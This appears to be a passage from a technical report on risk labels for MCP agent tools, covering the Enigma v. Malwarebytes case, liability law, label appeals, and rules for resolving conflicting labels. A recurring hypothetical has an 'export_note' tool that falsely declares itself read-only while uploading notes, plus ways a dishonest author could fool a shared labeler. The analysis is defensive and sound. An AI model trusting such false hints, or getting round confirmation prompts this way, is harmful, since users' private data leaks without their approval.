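A labeler that publishes strict labels may have to defend them in court. The main US example is *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, a dispute between two makers of anti-malware software. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in the case in 2023, and the trial court, the US District Court for the Northern District of California, issued an order in June 2024.

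In October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for "potentially unwanted programs". Its software then began labeling two Enigma products as threats and blocking them. Enigma alleges that this was retaliation for its lawsuit against a website affiliated with Malwarebytes. Enigma sued Malwarebytes within days of the change. That December, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software, and Malwarebytes responded by marking all of Enigma's web addresses "malicious".

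The case depended on two legal questions that would also matter to anyone who labels tools. The first was whether Malwarebytes could be sued. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects providers of filtering software from many lawsuits over what they block, and the trial court dismissed the case on that ground. In 2019, the appeals court reversed the dismissal, holding that the protection doesn't cover blocking "driven by anticompetitive animus", meaning a wish to harm a competitor.

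The second question was whether a warning states a fact or an opinion, since only a false statement of fact can count as false advertising under the federal Lanham Act. The trial court considered all the labels opinions, but in 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed by two votes to one. It held that when a security company calls a competitor's program "malicious" or a "threat", people will reasonably take this to mean that the program is malware, which can be checked. It found "potentially unwanted" too vague to be a statement of fact. The dissenting judge considered all three terms subjective and warned that the ruling would discourage security companies from classifying programs.

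In 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Enigma's three remaining claims against Malwarebytes go ahead. It found that the threat labels could count as advertising because, according to Enigma, Malwarebytes showed them during free trials and near an "Upgrade Now" button. Enigma also said it had received hundreds of complaints from users, some of whom believed its products were malware. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, a post on his law blog, Goldman had expected the court to dismiss the case a third time, partly because it hadn't yet decided whether a threat label counts as advertising.

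None of these rulings decided that the labels were false. At this stage, a court has to assume the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether they would be enough to win. Malwarebytes argued that its website explained what "threat" and "malicious" meant, but the court considered it too early to judge whether that explanation was enough.

### What the case means for tool labels

The wording of a label affects the legal risk. A court could check a claim like "Sends data to an outside address", so a labeler that got it wrong would have trouble calling it an opinion. "High risk" is vaguer and probably safer for the labeler, but a host can do much less with it. A labeler shouldn't choose vague words to reduce that risk, because a false-advertising claim needs a false statement, and a log of the upload by `export_note` would be a strong defense. Showing the definition next to the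 label would also help, instead of putting it on a separate web page that the user may never open.

Whether a label counts as commercial speech also depends on the labeler's business. In the 2024 order, the court distinguished Malwarebytes from publishers of industry databases, such as one that gives insurers information about drugs. Earlier courts had held that those databases weren't commercial speech. A university lab that labels `export_note` and sells nothing looks more like one of those publishers. A company that sells its own notes server, or a host maker that labels a rival's tools, looks more like Malwarebytes. A neutral labeler could still face other claims, such as defamation, and might find even a weak lawsuit too expensive to fight.

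The case concerned only warnings. A server author who loses sales because of a warning knows about it and has a reason to sue. Users harmed by a lenient label may never learn that their notes were uploaded. Even if they did, the labeler might already have disclaimed responsibility, as TRUSTe did by telling users in its terms not to rely on its certifications. If labelers fear lawsuits mainly from server authors, they will have a reason to be lenient. To correct this, Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they negligently approve an untrustworthy site, though he noted that similar lawsuits against auditors and credit-rating agencies had mixed results.

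### What the law asks of host makers and deployers

A user harmed by a wrong label would more likely make a claim against the company that built or ran the agent. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the defect is in someone else's component, as long as the manufacturer integrated that component or agreed to its integration. A court would have to decide whether listing a server in a host's directory counts as agreement, and whether a server that the user added herself is outside the host maker's control.

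The directive would apply differently to the two faulty tools on the notes server. It compensates people for lost data unless they used the data for professional purposes, so a user whose diary disappeared through `delete_note` might have a claim, but a company that lost its business records would not. The directive also leaves breaches of privacy to other laws, so it wouldn't by itself cover the upload by `export_note`. And since it doesn't treat information as a product, it probably doesn't cover a label published in a database, though it does cover a host that acts on the label.

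The EU's AI Act divides responsibility differently, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Most agents that search notes or send email won't be in this class. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies tools built into it, covering the information the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish their tools under a free and open-source license are exempt, which would include many MCP server authors. Under Article 26, a *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. When these duties take effect, a company whose hiring agent relies on unchecked hints could have trouble showing that it oversees the agent properly.

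The US has no federal statute on who is liable for an agent's tool calls, so an injured user would have to rely on general rules about negligence, contracts and deceptive business practices. In California, Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care.

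Labels could become evidence on that point. A host maker might defend itself by showing that it relied on a labeler with a good record. A user might point out that MCP's specification requires hosts to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and that the host skipped the prompt because of such a hint. No court appears to have ruled on either argument, or on any wrong label for an agent tool, so companies can't yet know how much a label protects them.

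### Appeals and corrections

Lawsuits are too slow to correct labels. Enigma's suit against Malwarebytes was still at its opening stage after more than seven years. Enigma says an affiliate also asked Malwarebytes to explain and reconsider its label for a later product, but got no formal explanation, and the label didn't change. TRUSTe's users, by contrast, complained about sites it had approved, but nothing happened then either.

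A label database therefore has to accept challenges that a label is too strict or too lenient. Server authors will contest warnings, but almost none will report that their own tool's label is too lenient. Users, administrators and other labelers have to be able to report those labels, and rechecking labels at random can find lenient ones that nobody has reported.

A workable procedure for `export_note` would go like this:

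1. The labeler publishes the warning with its evidence, the definition it used and the hash of the version it tested, and notifies the server's author.
2. The author submits a challenge that names the disputed part of the label, for example "this tool sends no data out", and supplies code or a test that supports it.
3. A reviewer who didn't assign the original label repeats the test on the same version, and decides by a fixed deadline.
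4. The database publishes the decision with reasons, and sends any correction to every host that has a copy of the old label.

If the labeler has seen an upload, it should publish the warning without waiting for the author's reply. Advance notice would help an honest author fix a mistake, but it would give a dishonest one time to hide the code.

The database also needs a rule for what hosts do while a challenge is open. A warning backed by evidence should stay in place until the decision. If someone submits credible evidence that a "read-only" label is false, hosts should start prompting users immediately and continue until the decision. A rival could abuse this rule by filing false reports against a popular server. Requiring evidence that a reviewer can reproduce would prevent most of that, and the database could hold reports from people who have repeatedly been wrong until they are reviewed.

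An author who releases a corrected version needs a new review rather than an appeal. The old warning was accurate for the old version, and some users will still have that version installed.

Edelman suggested that regulators either require certifiers to publish the complaints they receive or collect and count complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. A label database could publish how many challenges it received, how many labels it changed in each direction, and how long each decision took. A labeler that never reversed a label after thousands of challenges would look suspicious, as TRUSTe did. One that reversed only its warnings would also deserve a closer look, since it might be giving in to the server authors who complain most.

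## Should outside labels replace the server's hints or be combined with them?

A host that uses outside labels still receives the server's own hints with every tool list. For `export_note` the two conflict, because the author declares the tool read-only and the university lab has found that it sends data out. The host maker could ignore the author's hint, combine it with the lab's label, accept it only if someone certifies it, or protect the user by other means and keep labels only for information.

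### Ignoring hints from untrusted servers

In the original review, Basil Hosmer wanted hosts to ignore every annotation from a server they don't trust. He didn't say what hosts should use instead, but outside labels are the obvious replacement.

The best argument for his rule is that a false reassuring hint takes no effort to write and looks the same as a true one. In the developer blog post *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy writes that careful authors and lying authors "look identical to the protocol". Using hints only where no outside label exists doesn't solve this. A dishonest author can publish the notes server under a new name that no outsider has labeled yet, and the false hint would then decide whether the user sees a prompt.

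Hosmer's rule has two drawbacks. Users see prompts for every honestly labeled tool that outside labelers haven't reached. The host also ignores authors' warnings, which are more credible than their reassurances because authors gain very little by calling a harmless tool destructive. If a third party has cleared a tool and its author then marks it destructive, the third party may have missed something or the tool may have changed, and either is a good reason to prompt. A better version of the rule would ignore only the reassuring hints.

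### Keeping hints as one input

In the Model Context Protocol post of March 2026, Hungerford and her co-authors would keep the hints and feed them to a policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules to tool calls. They argue that hints needn't be perfectly trustworthy if the engine checks them against other signals. For example, an engine could skip the prompt for a tool marked read-only only if an outside labeler agrees and the server has no network access. This uses information that server authors already supply, and a company can give more weight to hints from its own servers than to hints from a stranger's.

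Combining the server's hints with other signals works only if those signals are independent of the server's author. This rules out labels based on the tool's description, which the author also writes. If an engine adds up points, reassuring hints can also cancel a warning. In Spring AI Playground, for example, an author can lower a tool's risk score by a point by declaring the tool safe to repeat.

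### Requiring richer labels and certifying them

Doshi and colleagues want servers to supply mandatory tags, and they propose certification as one way to establish trust in outside tools. In Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026), the company's chief executive, Craig McLuckie, makes a commercial version of the argument. He wants a registry to act as a "trust broker" that checks hints against source code, so that its customers can base rules on them. Servers from outside the registry would keep the cautious defaults.

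Server labels have the clearest advantage when they describe data. An outside labeler can test `search_notes` in advance but can't know whether a note it later returns will contain a recipe or a diagnosis. The server could tag that note "private" as it sends it. Doshi and colleagues point out that without such tags, someone has to label the data by hand or software has to guess the label from the data's source.

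For the same reason, certification can't cover these tags completely. A certifier can check how the server's code assigns them, but can't check all the tags it will assign to notes that haven't been written yet. Certifiers would also face the same labor costs and trouble with remote servers as other outside labelers. Mandatory fields might not improve accuracy either, because an author who has to fill in a dozen tags for each of 50 tools has a strong reason to copy them from a template.

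### Relying on enforcement

Gyorgy's post says the real protection comes from outside MCP, through sandboxes, network rules, scanners that don't rely on the server's claims, and the host's choice of servers. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), an independent guide to Codex CLI, likewise attributes that agent's security to its rules engine and a sandbox built on operating-system restrictions, rather than to hints.

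A sandbox without network access would stop a local copy of `export_note` from uploading anything, even if every labeler had missed the upload. According to Hungerford and her co-authors, developers of autonomous agents tend to prefer sandboxing because they regard confirmations as friction, while businesses want more annotations than MCP has now.

But a sandbox can't block an action that the tool needs for its ordinary work. The notes server needs permission to erase notes, and the sandbox can't distinguish an old draft from a diary. An email tool needs network access. The sandbox also can't restrict remote servers. Some other mechanism has to determine which of these calls need a prompt, and Codex CLI itself uses the server's hints for that.

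A host can combine enforcement with labels. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks on MCP by which of six layers should stop them, from the model's developer to the registry. Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point at which somebody has the authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer in case the primary one fails. The paper identifies the host as the last programmable control point before a tool runs, and finds that hosts and registries have less protection than individual tools. It bases its assignments on who controls each layer, not on tests of which defenses work. The assignments are a reason to have a fallback, but they don't show which of two conflicting labels a host should believe.

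### Where the annotation proposals stand

Any new annotation would enter MCP through a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* describes a "Draft" as a SEP that has a sponsor and is undergoing informal review. At the time of the March post, a SEP labeled "Proposal" had no sponsor.

| SEP | Subject | Status on 16 March 2026 | Interest group's agenda, 20 April 2026 |
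|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and sensitivity of data | Draft | Draft |
| 1984 | A broader set of annotations for governance and user experience | Draft | Draft |
| 1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| 1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal | Not listed |
| 1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal | Not listed |

On 26 November 2026, the official index of Model Context Protocol proposals listed only accepted and final ones, and it included none of these five. The index doesn't show which of the five remain open. Under the protocol's current guidelines, maintainers close a proposal as dormant if it has had no sponsor for 180 days. That rule would have applied to the last three by mid-September unless they found sponsors after March.

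A proposal needs a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the Core Maintainers. They review proposals from six months before a release until a freeze date, so open proposals could still enter the revision due in March 2027. Supporters of SEP-1984 will have to answer an objection that the maintainer Jonathan Hefner raised against an early draft: "It's not clear to me exactly how a client would behave differently".

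The Tool Annotations Interest Group reviews these proposals together but can only make recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated 20 April 2026, names Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI as facilitators and also lists participants from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Nordstrom. It leaves the meeting frequency "TBD". In late November, the protocol's official site still had the same mission and open questions for the group. Under the current guidelines an interest group can't sponsor a proposal, so this one would need the support of the Core Maintainers or of a working group, which the interest group could start itself.

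None of the five proposals appears to provide for labels from anyone except the server. SEP-1913 would let a server mark the data it returns as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and the host would carry those marks through the session. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft, who posted sample code for the proposal as kapil8811 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, describes the code as a way for servers to declare this information. The three single-hint proposals would add to the annotations that servers already write.

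*SEP-1862*, a related proposal by Morrow (writing as SamMorrowDrums, 2025), would make the server's labels more precise by letting hosts ask about a particular call. The host would send a `tools/resolve` request with the tool's name and intended inputs, and the server would reply with hints for that call. If a file tool has to be labelled destructive because it can delete files, the server could then label a simple read as safe. This would spare users of honest servers many prompts, but a server that gives false hints in its tool list could also give them here. The request would also send the inputs to the server before the user has approved the call. That would reveal only a note's number for `export_note`, but it would reveal the message itself for a tool that posts messages.

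Anyone who wants to try outside labels now could use `_meta`, a field in each tool's definition that accepts custom entries. A company's gateway could write the lab's label there for the company's own host to read, but off-the-shelf hosts would ignore it. The March post recommends `_meta` for organizations that run both the server and the client, and for testing an idea before proposing it.

### A resolution order, applied to the notes server

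A host that has several labels for one tool needs a rule for choosing among them. It could rank the labelers, starting with those closest to the user, and use the first label it finds:

1. If the user's administrator has labeled the tool, use that label.
2. Otherwise, use the host maker's label if it is current.
3. Otherwise, use a label from a third party that the user or company trusts, if its hashes match the tool.
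4. Otherwise, use the server's hint if the server is trusted.
5. Otherwise, treat the tool as destructive and prompt.

Alternatively, the host could collect every label that passes these checks and apply the strictest. Under this rule, a missing label can't count as a warning, because otherwise every tool that lacked even one of the four labels would cause a prompt. The host uses the cautious default only when it has no usable label.

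Suppose a home user's host trusts the notes server because she installed it. The lab has cleared `search_notes` and reported the upload by `export_note`, and nobody has labeled `delete_note`. Under both rules, searches run and the host prompts before an export or a deletion. If the lab had never examined `export_note`, both rules would accept the trusted server's false hint and the upload would go ahead.

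The rules can give different results when labelers disagree. Suppose an administrator at the user's company cleared `search_notes` after testing it, but cleared `export_note` after reading only its description. A scanner has flagged `search_notes` by mistake. The lab has now labeled `delete_note` too.

| Tool | Administrator | Third parties | Server | First label in the order | Strictest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
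| `search_notes` | Safe | Scanner: risky (false alarm) | Read-only | Runs | Prompts |
| `delete_note` | None | Lab: deletes data | None | Prompts | Prompts |
| `export_note` | Safe (wrong) | Lab: sends data out | Read-only (false) | Runs | Prompts |

If an employee's agent makes 40 searches, three deletions and two exports in a week, the order produces three prompts and lets both exports upload data without approval. The strictest-label rule produces 45 prompts, including one before each export. Of the 42 extra prompts, 40 would be unnecessary, and by the time an export came up she might be approving everything.

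The strictest-label rule causes more false alarms with each labeler the host adds. In the earlier example of 1,000 tools, one labeler wrongly flagged 79 harmless ones. Four such labelers would together flag 272 if their mistakes were independent. Even one bad labeler could make the host prompt for almost everything if it worked like the scanners that rated nearly 97 percent of MCPZoo's servers as risky. If the host instead follows the order, lower-ranked labelers add no prompts for tools that a higher-ranked one has labeled.

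The rule also prevents administrators from using what they know. If the company backs up its notes every hour, its administrator might reasonably decide that deletions need no prompt. The lab's label on `delete_note` would still be correct, but it would trigger a prompt every time.

### A wrong label at the top

The order failed on `export_note` because the administrator's mistaken label outranked the lab's correct warning. The administrator knows more than the lab about the company, but only the lab had run the tool. A ranking based only on who wrote the label doesn't account for whether they had run the tool.

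An old label can do the same damage even if it was once correct. The procedure checks that the host maker's label is current and that a third party's label matches the tool, but it accepts the administrator's label unconditionally. Suppose the administrator examined the code of `export_note` before its author added the upload. Her "safe" label would keep overriding the lab's newer warning. The host should therefore drop an administrator's reassuring label when the tool's hash changes, as it does with everyone else's.

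A host could avoid most of these failures by adding an exception to the order. If a lower-ranked labeler has observed a harmful effect and published the evidence, the host prompts the user despite a higher-ranked "safe" label. The administrator can examine the evidence and dismiss the warning for that version, giving a reason such as the hourly backups. In the company example, the host would prompt for exports because the lab has a log of the upload. Searches would run without a prompt because the scanner supplied only an alert. The employee would see five prompts that week, all for deletions or uploads, and no upload would go ahead without her approval.

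The exception should also cover a warning from the server. The server's author knows the code, so the host can act on the warning without waiting for a log.

Administrators would have to spend time on these warnings, and a dishonest labeler could fake a log. The host limits this problem by accepting warnings only from labelers that the user or company has chosen, but a false warning would still cause prompts until somebody tried to reproduce the test. The exception does nothing if no labeler has seen the upload, which is likely when the notes server is remote.

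### The same mistake in every host

A shared database can make every host wrong at once, even if it causes no more errors on average than separate labeling. Suppose 50 host makers label `export_note` independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing it to run without a prompt. On average, five hosts would make this error, and the chance that all 50 would is practically zero. If all 50 instead use one database with the same 10 percent chance of error, the average is still five, but there is a 10 percent chance that every host makes the error and otherwise none do.

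The database would probably be wrong less often, because one careful test could replace 50 quick looks. It would also be a more attractive target, because an author who wants to hide an upload would have only one labeler to fool and could check the published label to see whether the deception had worked.

McLuckie's trust broker has this weakness. He argues that a company's policy engine doesn't have to solve the trust problem because the registry has already solved it. One of his sample rules automatically approves read-only tools from servers that the registry has verified. If the registry's reviewers missed the upload in `export_note`, every customer with that rule would stop getting the prompt, and no later step would check the label.

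Adding databases doesn't help if they copy one another's labels. Each record should name whoever originally assigned the label, so that the host can count the copies as one label.

A shared database also spreads corrections. Once someone demonstrates the upload, changing one record can correct the label for all 50 hosts at their next download. Before then, hosts could limit the damage by acting on new warnings immediately but waiting a week before acting on a new "safe" label, so that others have time to challenge it. Users would see an extra week of prompts after each release, and a server that released a new version every few days would never get past the waiting period.

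For a local notes server, a sandbox is the kind of fallback that Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend, because it can block the upload even when every host has the same wrong label. The host doesn't have that protection with a remote server, so it should have labels from two labelers who examined the tool separately before it stops prompting for a remote tool that handles private data. Both labelers could still miss an upload that only the server's operator can see.
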